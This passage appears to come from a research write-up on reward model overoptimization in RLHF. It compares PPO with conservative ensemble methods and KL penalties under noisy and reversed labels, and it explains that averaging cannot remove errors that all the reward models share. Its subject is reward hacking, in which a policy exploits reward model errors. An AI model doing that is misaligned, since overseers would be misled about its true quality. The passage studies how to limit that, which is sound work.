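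With PPO, the cautious methods alone reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it completely. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final true reward.

Errors specific to one training run therefore cause a substantial part of the harm. Huang and colleagues found that the random seed hardly affects held-out accuracy, so reward models can have almost the same accuracy on held-out rankings and still fail on different answers. Coste and colleagues trained for five epochs, which may have made errors specific to one run more common than after one epoch.

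The results with reversed labels also show the limits of averaging. All five models learned from the same wrong labels, and averaging keeps whatever errors they share. The cautious methods can help when only some of the models overrate an answer, but if all five do, even the lowest score is too high. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a 2023 study in which Eisenstein and colleagues likewise concluded that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation without eliminating it.
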